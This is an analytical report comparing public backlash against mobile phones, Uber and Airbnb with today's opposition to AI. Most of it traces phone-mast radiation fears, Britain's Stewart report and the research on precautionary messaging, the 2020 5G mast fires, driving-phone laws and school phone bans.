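# Public backlash against mobile phones, ride-hailing and short-term rentals, compared with AI

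## What is being compared, and how backlash is measured

Mobile phones, ride-hailing apps and short-term rental sites are now ordinary parts of life in much of the world, but each faced lawsuits and bans as it spread. People cite these histories, along with older ones such as the printing press and the mechanical loom, in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), especially the chatbots and image generators that came into general use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Opinion writers often make the comparison. Jassem (2026), in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, observed that game-changing technologies have always vexed politicians and regulators, and Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, offered history as a guide to a time that can feel unprecedented. These comparisons raise the question of whether anger at AI is the usual reaction to a new technology,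 which fades as people get used to it, or something different.

### The three earlier technologies

Motorola introduced its handheld mobile phone in the United States in 1983. Car telephones had existed for decades, but a person could carry this one. It worked on a cellular network, which divides a region into small areas with a base station in each so that the same radio frequencies can serve many callers at once. Calestous Juma was a Harvard scholar whose book *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) covers 600 years of resistance to new technologies. He wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* that the first model cost $4,000, weighed two pounds and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of talk. Americans, he wrote, dismissed it as a toy for the rich. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 84 per cent of people worldwide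 aged ten and over now own a mobile phone. The share is above 95 per cent in high-income countries and 57 per cent in low-income ones.

Uber's founders set up the company in San Francisco in 2009 and opened the service there in 2010. Ride-hailing means ordering a car and driver through an app, which finds the passenger by the phone's location signal, offers the trip to a nearby driver, sets the fare and charges a card. Uber first offered licensed limousines, but within a few years Uber and its rival Lyft let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. Uber reported 215 million monthly users and 4.1 billion trips for the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That is about 45 million trips a day, though both counts include food and other deliveries.

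A short-term rental is a home or room let for days or weeks. Householders took in lodgers long before Airbnb, and holiday cottages were already on the web in the 1990s. Airbnb's founders began in 2007 by renting visitors air mattresses in their San Francisco flat, and opened the website in 2008. Airbnb added payment through the site and reviews of guests and hosts, which made a stranger's spare room on a residential street about as easy to book as a hotel. The company now reports more than five million hosts and over two billion guest arrivals since it started.

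Mobile phones created a market that hardly existed before, whereas Uber and Airbnb entered trades that cities already regulated. Uber faced taxi licensing, and Airbnb faced hotel and housing rules. Their opponents could therefore complain of unfairness and illegality from the first day, while critics of mobile phones had to argue that phones caused a new kind of harm that required new rules.

### Three measures of backlash

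Backlash means organised or widespread opposition to a technology. It can be measured through opinion polls, legal restrictions, and direct action such as strikes or sabotage. Juma, interviewed in The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, listed similar forms of outright opposition, including recruitment campaigns, blocking laws and the vandalism of research facilities. He also mentioned quieter responses, such as putting off a purchase or asking for more information about the risks. These slow a technology's adoption but do not amount to backlash.

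The three kinds of evidence often lead to different conclusions. Polls record opinions that people may never act on, and people can disapprove of something they use every day. The economist Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, grants that many people use AI by choice, although far more Americans expect it to harm society than to help. Respondents may also answer differently about society than about their own lives, so a poll result means little unless the reader knows which question the pollster asked.

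Laws can restrict something that almost everybody likes. Nearly every adult in a rich country owns a mobile phone, and many of those countries forbid drivers to hold one at the wheel. Many people who support that rule own phones themselves and object to only one use of them. A small, well-organised group can also get laws passed without much public anger. Juma's example is margarine in the United States, where legislators taxed it and regulated its labelling, production and sale, in his view to block the product. Butter producers had more to gain from those rules than shoppers did. A count of bans therefore reflects influence over lawmakers as well as the number of people who object.

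Direct action takes the fewest people. The standard example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reports that active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, in an industry that employed as many as a million. The government still sent around 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Similarly, a few thousand taxi drivers can close the centre of a city on a day when many of its residents are content to order an Uber. Such a strike is good evidence that the drivers feel badly hurt, but poor evidence of what the rest of the city thinks.

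### Users, incumbents and bystanders

A small group can produce a large protest, so it matters who is objecting. Users choose the technology because it does something for them. They include phone owners, passengers and guests, as well as the drivers and hosts who earn money through the apps. Incumbents are the businesses and workers whose income the technology threatens, such as hotels and taxi drivers. Bystanders are harmed or inconvenienced by the technology without choosing to use it. They include people who live near a phone mast, a flat let to weekend visitors, or a data centre where computers train or run AI models.

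One person can belong to all three groups. A hotel worker in Barcelona might book an Airbnb for a holiday in Lisbon, worry that Airbnb is taking guests from the hotel, and have a landlord who would rather let their flat to tourists.

Juma argues that people oppose technologies because they fear losing income, identity, a worldview or power, not simply because the technologies are new or out of ignorance. In an interview carried by the Cayman Compass, he named three sources of opposition: people with a commercial interest in the existing product, people who identify with it, and people who may lose power when it goes. This describes incumbents well but bystanders less well, since bystanders may have no attachment to hotels or taxis and simply not want suitcases on the stairs at two in the morning. Their opposition fits better with Juma's finding that opposition hardens when people expect a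 small part of society to benefit while a wider part bears the risks, or when they expect the risks soon and the benefits much later.

He also holds that perception, not evidence, drives resistance. That is hard to accept as a general rule. A taxi driver whose takings drop after Uber arrives has evidence of loss, and so does a tenant whose building fills with tourists. Some fears about new technologies do go beyond the evidence, and the fear of radiation from phone masts may be one of them. Each complaint has to be examined separately to see whether it rests on a measured harm, a possible harm or a mistake.

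Wanting to stop a newcomer is also different from being able to. Frieden (2020), a political scientist, modelled how established economic interests receive an innovation. In his model they may take it over and keep others out, block it, encourage it, or tax it while letting new firms in. Which of these happens depends on six features of the innovation:

- whether its effects are broad or narrow;
- whether it competes with the elite's sources of income or adds to them;
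- whether it depends on a particular location;
- whether people can conceal it;
- whether others can easily copy it;
- whether it needs a large fixed investment.

Location and concealment are enough to distinguish several of the cases. A phone mast or a data centre is fixed and visible, and an official can refuse the permit. A flat let by the night is also fixed but easy to hide, so a city that bans such lettings still has to find them. Frieden's model fits taxi drivers less well, because its incumbents are an economic elite with a hold on policy. That describes a hotel chain or the owner of a large taxi fleet better than a driver who rents a cab by the shift.

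### Diffusion and preemption

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, measured by the share of people who use it over time. The share usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening once most of the people who want the technology have it. The measure only works with a fixed population and a fixed definition of "use". The ITU figure counts people who own a phone. A count of subscriptions would be higher, because many people have more than one. Uber's 215 million are customers active in a given month across all its markets, so that number should not be compared with a national survey asking whether people have ever tried a chatbot.

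Guadamuz (2026), in *Are we really living through a technology backlash?*, described a guest on a BBC programme about data centres who objected that nobody had voted for this technology. Guadamuz replied that people vote for technologies all the time by choosing whether to use them, and that no amount of publicity will produce adoption where there is no demand. On that view, wide use itself indicates consent, and a complaint from someone who keeps using the product should count for less.

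Krugman disputes the premise for AI, arguing that a significant part of its use is not voluntary, since employers require it of their staff and Google built it into search without a way to opt out. Guadamuz's sense of choice fits someone who opens a chatbot at home, but not an office worker whose manager tracks how often she uses one. People who live beside a data centre still have to live with it even if they never use a chatbot. Use also becomes necessary over time, as it has with phones for managing a bank account, so high diffusion late in a technology's life is weaker evidence of free choice than the same figure early on.

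Preemption occurs when a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to regulate something. For example, an American state legislature might take the licensing of ride-hailing away from its cities. Counting legal restrictions can understate backlash, because preemption can eliminate a city's rules while its residents remain as angry as before. Preemption also moves the dispute to a level of government where the balance of influence may be different. Local taxi owners who know every member of the city council may know nobody in the state capital, where a large company can afford to hire lobbyists.

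### What an argument from history claims

Anyone who cites mobile phones or Uber to predict the future of AI is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of such arguments. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. Here the source is an earlier technology, the target is AI, and the feature is an outcome, for example that the protests died down and most people went on using the product. The similarities may support the conclusion strongly or hardly at all, but they never make it certain.

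Counting the resemblances between two cases is not enough to show that they will turn out alike. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with flocking. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 study of analogy in science is still a starting point for the subject, set a stricter requirement. The features shared by the known case and the new one must be causally connected to the feature being predicted, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Anyone arguing from historical precedent is therefore claiming both that the cases share certain features and that those features produced the outcome in the earlier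 case.

Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and correctly predicted from them that pointed rods would attract lightning, without a causal theory. But Franklin could propose a test of his prediction: "Let the experiment be made." No one can rerun the 2010s with AI in place of Uber, so a historical argument has to rely more on its account of causes.

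Juma told The Conversation that people in Africa at first worried that mobile phones might give them cancer, and that the worry faded once they saw how useful the phones were. Applying this to AI requires showing that the visible benefits made the worry fade, rather than, say, falling prices or the passage of time, and that AI offers comparably visible benefits to the people worried about it. The choice of precedent also matters. In the same interview, Juma noted that genetically modified crops continue to meet opposition across Africa, partly because people see them as a risk to existing farming systems. Whether a forecaster expects fears of AI to fade or last will therefore depend on whether they start from phones or from the crops.

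Stronger conclusions also need more support. An analogy may give reason to think an outcome is more likely, or it may only show that a possibility deserves investigation. The claim that opposition to AI might fade, as opposition to phones did in some places, needs little support, but the claim that it will fade needs a great deal.

Precedents have uses besides prediction. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has applications across the whole economy. Hatz replies that an analogy does not need a close likeness to provide concepts, warn of policies that will not work, or bring ambitious proposals into serious discussion. She also sees a lesson in finding that a successful nuclear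 policy would fail for AI because of some difference between them. Likewise, a clear difference between AI and ride-hailing or short-term rentals may teach as much as a likeness.

There are two competing views of the backlash against AI. One, which Transformer states plainly, is that AI is meeting the same alarm that has greeted new technologies for centuries, and that the opposition will be noisy but will fail. The other, held by Krugman and by Wooldridge (2026) in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, is that the hostility goes beyond ordinary wariness of change and is becoming a political force of its own.

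## Phone masts and the fear of radiation

The earliest alarm about mobile phones was that handsets might cause cancer. In January 1993 David Reynard, a Florida widower, went on American television to blame his wife's fatal brain tumour on her phone. He sued the companies behind it, and in 1995 a federal court rejected the case for lack of scientific evidence. In *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution*, the sociologist Burgess traced how the fear still spread from the United States, where interest waned, to Australia and then Europe. Along the way, its focus shifted from handsets to phone masts, the towers and rooftop antennas that connect phones to the network. Australian parents chained themselves to the fences around the masts.

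In Britain the scare began in April 1996, when the *Sunday Times* warned that mobile phones might "fry" the brain. BBC programmes took up the story, and newspapers covered it for years. *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), usually called the Stewart report, contains the best record of the coverage. It was written by the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, a government-commissioned inquiry chaired by Sir William Stewart. The group reviewed 641 press cuttings and 76 television and radio programmes from January 1999 to February 2000. Of these, 79 per cent alleged that phones or masts damaged health, while 9 per cent either reported no harm or concluded that the evidence was too thin to tell.

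Mobile phone sales grew rapidly despite the fear of radiation. At the end of the 1980s, less than 1 per cent of Britons subscribed to a mobile service. By April 2000 they had about 25 million phones, some four million of them bought over the previous Christmas. By late 2001 they had 42 million, in a population of about 58 million.

### Why the protests turned to masts

A base station can handle only a limited number of calls at once, so a company that gains customers in a town has to add base stations there, each serving a smaller area, as well as building in places its network does not yet reach. Britain had about 20,000 base stations of the largest type in 2000, and Stewart's group expected the total number of all sizes to roughly double within a few years. As their networks grew, operators built masts where their customers lived. Planning rules at the time let them put up a mast of up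 to 15 metres in a residential street without a full planning application, and residents complained to the group that some had gone up in the middle of the night.

A mast is much more powerful than a phone, but it is much further away. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so their intensity falls with the square of the distance. If an antenna sent out 60 watts evenly in all directions, the intensity at a distance of *r* metres would be 60/(4π*r*²) watts per square metre, or about 2 milliwatts per square metre at 50 metres. Real antennas concentrate the power into a flat beam about fifty times stronger, so the peak on the ground 50 metres from a 10-metre mast is about 100 milliwatts per square metre. The Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones calculated that the heating effect there would be about 5,000 times smaller than the maximum at 2.2 centimetres from a phone's antenna. Government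 radiation scientists had measured the fields around 17 base stations, eight of them on school roofs, and never found more than 10 milliwatts per square metre, a tenth of the calculated peak.

Phone users get most of their radiation exposure from the phone itself. A phone transmits at higher power when the signal is weak, so moving a mast away from a neighbourhood can increase the dose to the heads of people making calls there.

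The difference between phones and masts is choice. For *The (co-)production of public uncertainty*, Stilgoe (2007) interviewed members of the Stewart group. One explained that people were on the whole happy about phones because they could decide whether to buy one and how long to talk, but if a company has just put up a base station near your home, "there's not a hell of a lot you can do about that." Scientists who thought only about dose were at first bemused by people who used a mobile phone and campaigned against a mast. But these campaigners were consistent if they objected to a risk that someone else had chosen for them.

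People living near masts were also bystanders in the sense this comparison uses. Everyone on the network gains from a new mast, but only its neighbours live with the view, the possible fall in house prices and any risk. Juma expected opposition to harden when a few people benefit and many bear the risk. Masts had the opposite pattern, but the few who lived with the drawbacks organised. About 175 groups declared an interest in the subject. The Department of Health received 80 letters from the public, 50 about base stations and 30 about handsets, and the education department received 157 about masts in or near schools.

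### The Stewart report and the government's response

Tessa Jowell, the minister for public health, ordered the inquiry in spring 1999. She told Parliament that there was no consistent evidence of a health risk, but it would be wrong to ignore the public's concern. The group held open meetings in five cities, included two lay members and published its findings in May 2000.

The group concluded that masts posed no general risk to the health of people living nearby, because their exposure was likely to be a small fraction of the official limits. It also found that the balance of evidence on phones and masts together did not point to harm below those limits. But some experiments suggested that radiation below the limits could have biological effects, which might or might not matter to health. People also vary in their susceptibility, and mobile phones had not been common for long enough to rule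 out diseases that develop slowly. The group therefore declined to call the radiation wholly safe and recommended a precautionary approach, which means limiting exposure to a possible harm before it has been proven.

The group recommended that Britain adopt the international exposure limits, which for the public were about five times stricter than its own. Parents should discourage children from making non-essential calls. The strongest part of a mast's beam should not fall on school grounds unless the school and parents agreed. Every new mast, however short, should go through the normal planning process, and independent inspectors should check emissions at random. The group also accepted that a mast could harm people indirectly, through the distress of having it imposed on them. The danger for which it had the firmest evidence was using a phone while driving, which is unrelated to radiation.

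The memory of BSE, or mad cow disease, influenced the debate over phone masts. Ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to admit that it had probably killed people. Stewart told a committee of MPs in 2001, "Never again will any scientific committee say that there is no risk."

The government accepted the precautionary approach and, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, was "minded" to require full planning permission for all new masts. It changed its mind after consultation. The rules it introduced in August 2001 required operators to consult the public on short masts as widely as on any planning application, gave councils 56 days to decide, and made it compulsory to consult school governors about masts on or near a school. Masts under 15 metres still needed only a simplified procedure called prior approval, and a minister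 confirmed that October, in Hansard (2001), that there were no plans to require full permission for them. Residents gained a bigger say over the planning of masts, the issue that had most angered them, but not the full planning control that Stewart had recommended.

The emission checks began with schools. The highest reading in the first survey was 1/279 of the international limit and the lowest was just over a millionth of it, the environmental news service edie reported. Lisa Oldham of the campaign group Mast Sanity replied that the limits took account only of heating, so meeting them proved nothing about other effects. Measurements could not settle that argument because both sides accepted the readings but disagreed about whether the limit was right.

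### Did official caution create the fear?

Burgess thinks that governments made matters worse. He observes that public alarm did not match how widely people used mobile phones. Finland had the highest share of mobile phone users in the world but almost no worry about health effects. Italians were equally attached to their phones, but they often talked about "electrosmog", a word for the radiation from phones, masts and other transmitters, and Italy passed the world's strictest limits on it. Nearby villagers believed that Vatican Radio's transmitters were giving them cancer, and in 2001 the Italian government threatened to cut off the station's electricity. Britain had the most intense press coverage and the most elaborate official response.

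Since the physics was the same in all three countries, Burgess attributes the difference to newspapers and governments. In his account, British journalists built stories on single obscure studies, and ministers responded to the press as if it represented the public, even though the public was buying phones by the million. He argues that advising caution while finding no danger then led people to believe there must be something to worry about. The bioengineer Kenneth Foster similarly called it inconsistent for a committee to issue precautionary health advice while concluding that the weight of evidence pointed to no public health problem.

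Three countries are thin evidence for a theory, and they differ in many ways besides radiation policy. Phone sales are also poor evidence of what people thought about masts, for the reasons the Stewart group had heard at its meetings. The *Sunday Times* story and the letters about schools came before any official advice to be careful, so the advice cannot have started the fear in Britain, though it may have prolonged it. Burgess could answer that setting up the inquiry was already a signal.

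Stilgoe argues the reverse, that trust had collapsed before anyone in government recommended precaution and that the Stewart group was an attempt to win it back. Until 1999 the official voice was the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), whose limits guarded against heating, the only effect that scientists could reliably reproduce. When people asked about reports of other effects, the board replied that phones and masts complied with the limits. People were asking whether the limits were still adequate, and the board did not treat that as a question for laymen. Stilgoe draws on documents and 31 interviews, mostly with scientists. These are good evidence of how the experts saw their own difficulty, but only indirect evidence of public trust, which he did not measure.

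*Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006) reports on nine focus groups in London and Brighton, which included people who had protested against a mast and people who had never thought about the matter. Almost nobody knew that the government had a precautionary policy. Many did not believe it when told, because masts were still going up and the Treasury had just made billions from selling airwave rights to phone companies. Protesters took the details of the policy as confirmation of their views ("It makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns," said one), while some people with no strong opinion found it reassuring that the government was admitting uncertainty. The researchers saw no sign that the precautionary advice had created worry where there was none. Focus groups cannot show how common each reaction is, but a policy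 that hardly anyone has heard of is unlikely to have directly frightened the wider public.

*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports an experiment on how reading about precautions affects people's fear of electrosmog. All 246 participants, who were students and employees at the University of Innsbruck, read a short text that mentioned the debate about electrosmog and reported that an international commission considered the present limits adequate. One group read only this text. Three other groups each read about one precaution as well: advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7.

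All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened on average than the group that did not. Differences that large among the four groups would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times (*p* = 0.009), although the gap for the advice to minimise exposure fell just short of statistical significance. Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, and this made no difference. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was that local authorities wanted residents to help choose sites. Those who read this did not feel significantly more threatened, but they trusted the protection of public health less. Wiedemann and Schütz acknowledged that a critic might call the effects too small to matter, but pointed out that they were the opposite of what policymakers hoped for.

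Later work has weakened the finding but not reversed it. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) reported a similar result with 639 people at two Swiss universities. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) described an experiment in nine countries that gave only partial support, with smaller effects that appeared in only some countries. The experiment found no evidence in any of the countries that precaution reassures people.

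People who say on a questionnaire that they feel threatened also do not necessarily feel ill. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018), in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, tested whether precautionary advice causes nocebo responses, which are symptoms that come from expecting harm. They sat 137 people in front of a fake wifi transmitter, and those who had read the advice reported no more symptoms than those who had not.

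The largest recent test, *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), had 2,169 participants in Germany and Greece. Simple tips on reducing one's own exposure did not significantly raise worry (3.44 on a seven-point scale, against 3.31 without the tips) or lower trust. They did make people rate phones as more dangerous for anyone who took no precautions. Adding a paragraph to explain what "precaution" means raised worry to 3.61, though the researchers had expected it to help. Worry differed far more between the countries, averaging 2.55 in Germany and 4.30 in Greece. Part of the change since 2005 may be because these tips concerned what a phone user can do, whereas the 2005 texts mostly concerned what authorities do about masts.

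Burgess is therefore right that official caution does not reassure people, and it can make them slightly more uneasy. The experiments do not support his larger claim that official caution helped create the fear. An effect of a few tenths of a point on a scale is too small to explain Britain's mast protests, let alone the gap between Greece and Germany.

### The American route

In the United States, Section 704 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 left towns and counties in charge of where masts go, but barred them from refusing one because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet the limits set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator. This narrow preemption left other reasons for refusal in place. A local government must also decide within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. It may not unreasonably favour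 one company over its rivals or adopt rules that in effect keep mobile service out.

Towns still have considerable power to refuse masts. Courts have routinely upheld refusals where the town had evidence that a tower would spoil a view or lower the value of nearby homes, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Broadband Deployment*, but general dislike is not enough. One company won its case over a proposed mast disguised as a flagpole. The only evidence that it would be ugly came from a few residents who said they disliked poles but admitted they had no objection to flagpoles.

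Seventeen years after the Act, the Congressional Research Service still described the siting of masts as controversial in communities across the country, and many groups still objected on health grounds. Phone companies had complained that some applications had waited more than two years, and in 2009 the FCC responded by setting a norm of 90 days for deciding applications to add equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for other applications. In 2012 Congress required local governments to approve changes to a mast that did not substantially alter its size.

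Section 704 also makes it harder to tell why people opposed masts. A resident who fears radiation, and who knows that the council cannot act on that fear, has good reason to object to the mast's effect on the view instead. British planning had a milder form of this problem. A civil servant told Stilgoe that councils could take health into account, but that a mast's compliance with the exposure guidelines settled the question. In both countries, the official reasons for refusing masts probably understate how much people worried about their health and may overstate how much they cared about the skyline.

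### The fires of 2020 and the state of the evidence

In the first weeks of Britain's coronavirus lockdown in spring 2020, people began setting fire to phone masts. A rumour had spread online that 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, caused COVID-19 or helped it to spread. Radio waves can do neither. By late May there had been 87 mast fires. Many of the masts were not 5G, and one served an emergency hospital for COVID patients in Birmingham. Telephone engineers also faced abuse in the street, including some who were laying ordinary cables.

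A few people could have set all 87 fires, so the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 Britons for *Pylons ablaze* (2020) to find out how far sympathy for the attacks extended. People who believed more strongly in a link between 5G and the virus tended to be angrier, and angrier people were readier to justify the attacks and to say that they might do something similar. The pattern was strongest among the most paranoid. Because Jolley and Paterson asked all the questions at one time, they could not tell whether the belief produced the anger or angry people were drawn to the belief. Saying that an attack is justified is also very different from carrying one out. The arsonists had little in common with the parents of the 1990s, who had asked for a say over particular sites and for research into a risk that scientists had not yet ruled out.

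Much of that research now exists. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified radio waves from mobile phones as a possible carcinogen, based on what it called limited evidence linking phone use to two kinds of head tumour. The classification still stands, and campaigners often cite it. Evidence from people since then has mostly pointed against a link. In a 2024 review commissioned by the WHO, Ken Karipidis and colleagues pooled the studies in people and concluded with moderate confidence that phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer. Animal results are less clear. The US National Toxicology Program reported in 2018 that male rats developed heart tumours when researchers irradiated their whole bodies for nine hours a day over two years. The lowest dose was almost twenty times the limit for the public.

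The most direct answer on masts came from the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research (MTHR) programme, which Stewart had recommended. It began in 2001 with money from government and industry, and funded a study of childhood cancer near base stations because parents had asked about it. Paul Elliott and colleagues published the results in 2010. They compared 1,397 British children who had developed cancer before the age of five with 5,588 who had not, and found no link between cancer and how close the mother had lived to a mast during pregnancy, or the strength of its signal at her address.

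## Mobile phones in daily life: annoyance, driving laws and school bans

Few mobile phone owners campaigned against masts, but many disliked the way other people used their phones. Most Americans nevertheless welcomed the phone itself. In April and May 1999, interviewers for Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) asked people whether various developments of the previous ten years or so had been a change for the better, a change for the worse or not much of a change. Of the 757 respondents asked about cellular phones, 66 per cent said better, 22 per cent worse and 10 per cent not much of a change. The internet got 69 per cent for better and email 71, but the share who said worse was more than twice as high for cellular phones as for email. Nuclear energy, on a separate list covering the whole century, got 48 per cent for better and 30 per cent for worse.

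For its 2004 Invention Index, the Lemelson-MIT Program asked 1,023 American adults in November 2003 which invention they most hated but could not live without. According to MIT News, the mobile phone came first with 30 per cent, followed by the alarm clock with 25 and television with 23. The question required people to name something they hated, so the result does not mean that 30 per cent of Americans hated their phones. Stefan Marti, a researcher at MIT, thought people disliked phones either because they felt tethered to their own or because strangers used theirs in restaurants and cinemas.

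*Cell phone survey shows love-hate relationship* (2005) describes a University of Michigan telephone survey of 752 adults in March 2005. Of mobile phone owners, 83 per cent said the phone had made their lives easier, while 59 per cent of email users said the same of email. But 60 per cent said phone use in public had disturbed or irritated them, and 42 per cent of the whole sample wanted a law against talking on a phone in places such as museums, cinemas and restaurants.

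Phone users complained about phones at least as much as everyone else. In a 2006 survey covered by Live Science's *Cell Phones Make Many Americans Frustrated Liars*, loud calls bothered 82 per cent of all Americans and 86 per cent of phone users. Pew Research Center's *Cell phones and American adults*, based on 2,252 interviews in May 2010, reports that 91 per cent of users said their phone made them feel safer, but 42 per cent were irritated when a call or text interrupted them, and 86 per cent thought it rude to keep checking a phone during a meeting or conversation.

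In Pew Research Center's *Fewer Frequently Hear People Being Loud and Annoying on Cell Phones*, 74 per cent of adults said they at least occasionally encountered people being loud and annoying on their phones, but only 6 per cent of phone owners said their own phone use had drawn criticism or dirty looks. The share who frequently encountered this behaviour fell from 50 per cent in March 2006 to 39 per cent about six years later, although more people had phones by then. Manners may have improved, or people may have stopped noticing. Texting, which is quieter than calling, had also grown.

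### Handheld phones at the wheel

Fear of crashes, more than annoyance, produced the first laws on phone use. In 1997 Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani published a study of drivers whose collisions had damaged property but injured nobody. They used phone bills to check whether each driver had been on a call around the time of the crash, then checked the same driver's calls in an earlier period. The study compared drivers with themselves, so it does not matter that phone owners may drive differently from other people. They estimated that a phone conversation made a crash four times as likely, and found much the same risk for hands-free and handheld phones.

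New York became the first American state to ban handheld phones at the wheel when Governor George Pataki signed the law on 28 June 2001. He said that too many families had seen a relative hurt or killed by a driver using one, according to Work Truck's *New York Passes Nation's First Statewide Cell Phone Ban for Drivers* (2001). The law took effect that November. Most other states were quicker to restrict teenage drivers' phone use or ban texting than to ban handheld calls for all drivers. New Jersey restricted teenage drivers in January 2002, and Washington State banned texting from January 2008. By early 2014, 12 states banned handheld calls for all drivers, 37 had special rules for teenagers and 41 banned texting, according to *Driver Cellphone and Texting Bans in the United States*, a review by McCartt, Kidd and Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Only Arizona, Montana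 and South Carolina had none of these laws.

Most phone users seem to have accepted the restrictions these laws placed on them. More than 80 per cent of respondents to the 2005 Michigan survey agreed that phones were a major safety hazard when used by drivers, and 28 per cent of the phone users in the 2006 survey said they sometimes drove less safely than they should while using one.

Bans on handheld phones reduced drivers' use of them, though not always for long. Roadside observers in New York found 2.3 per cent of drivers holding a phone to their ear before the ban, 1.1 per cent shortly after it and 2.1 per cent a year later. A longer study of New York, Connecticut and the District of Columbia estimated that up to seven years after the bans, handheld use was 24 to 76 per cent lower than it would have been without them. Both findings can be true, because handheld use could return to its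 old level in a state with a ban and still be well below the level in states without one.

It is much less clear whether the bans prevented crashes. McCartt and colleagues found 13 studies with widely varying results. One compared collision insurance claims in four places that had banned handheld phones with claims in neighbouring states. Claims fell slightly in California and the District of Columbia, by amounts that could have been due to chance, and rose slightly in Connecticut and New York. If phone calls quadrupled the risk of a crash, and handheld calls had dropped as much as the observers thought, claims should have fallen noticeably.

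One possible explanation is that drivers moved their conversations to hands-free phones, which the 1997 study had found no safer. Another is that the fourfold figure was too high, because people may phone while driving when they are late or upset, which could itself make a crash more likely. Bhargava and Pathania tested the link between phone calls and crashes using the drop in call prices at 9 p.m. on many American phone plans. Calls that passed from one mast to another, a sign that the caller was moving, rose at that hour, but crashes did not. Some of those callers were passengers, however, so the result weakens the fourfold estimate but does not establish the true risk.

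Later laws banned drivers from holding a phone at all, since by then they were also scrolling and typing. Arizona passed one in 2019. By 2024 drivers there spent 26 per cent less time on handheld calls, according to IIHS's *Arizona's 'no holding' law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025), but scrolling and typing hardly changed. The study used data from insurers' safe-driving apps and compared Arizona with Nevada. IIHS had earlier linked similar laws to fewer rear-end crashes in Oregon and Washington, but not in California.

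### Why school bans came so late

Schools had their own rules about phones long before governments intervened. The first quantitative study of school bans, published in 2016, compared English schools that had already banned phones with others that had not. National laws were rare. France introduced a ban in 2018. In England the government announced one in 2021, and education unions dismissed it as a "distraction", according to The Guardian's *Put learners first Unesco calls for global ban on smartphones in schools* (2023). Ministers dropped the plan early in 2022 and left the decision to head teachers.

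School phone bans then spread quickly. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, began counting national bans in June 2023 and found them in 24 per cent of the world's education systems. The share was 40 per cent by early 2025 and 58 per cent, or 114 systems, by March 2026, according to Business Today's *Not just distraction* (2026). The Netherlands brought in restrictions in 2024. New Zealand did so that May, fulfilling a campaign pledge, according to The Star's *Phone bans are gaining ground in schools worldwide* (2024). The United States has no national ban, but 39 states had passed their own measures by March 2026.

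The bans in these counts vary widely. Some school systems forbid phones all day, others only in lessons, and many make exceptions for teaching or for pupils with a disability or illness. Estonia, Poland and several other countries only require each school to have a policy that restricts phones, which UNESCO does not treat as a strict national ban. Saudi Arabia withdrew its ban after disability groups objected on medical grounds, according to *To ban or not to ban?*, a post by UNESCO's GEM Report team.

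Mobile phones had been on sale for 40 years when the wave of school bans began, but the phones pupils carried had changed. Phones in 2001 made calls and sent texts. In 2011, 83 per cent of American adults owned a mobile phone but only about a third had a smartphone, according to eWeek's *Americans Using Phones to Avoid Talking* (2011). Smartphones then brought social media, video and games into classrooms. UNESCO officials attribute the growth in bans to concern about pupils' attention, cyberbullying and the wider influence of digital life on children. Scholars such as the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt had also argued that phones in school contributed to rising anxiety and depression among young people.

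Test scores added to the worry, because they began to fall in the United States and many other countries in 2013, just as fast mobile internet was spreading. The timing alone is weak evidence against phones, because other things changed too. Some researchers blame educational software, and others blame the weakening of rules that held schools accountable for their results. But the timing made phones an obvious suspect, and parents could see their children using them. Pew Research Center's *Majorities say mobile phones are good for society* (2019) reported that many fewer people thought phones had been good for children than for education or the economy.

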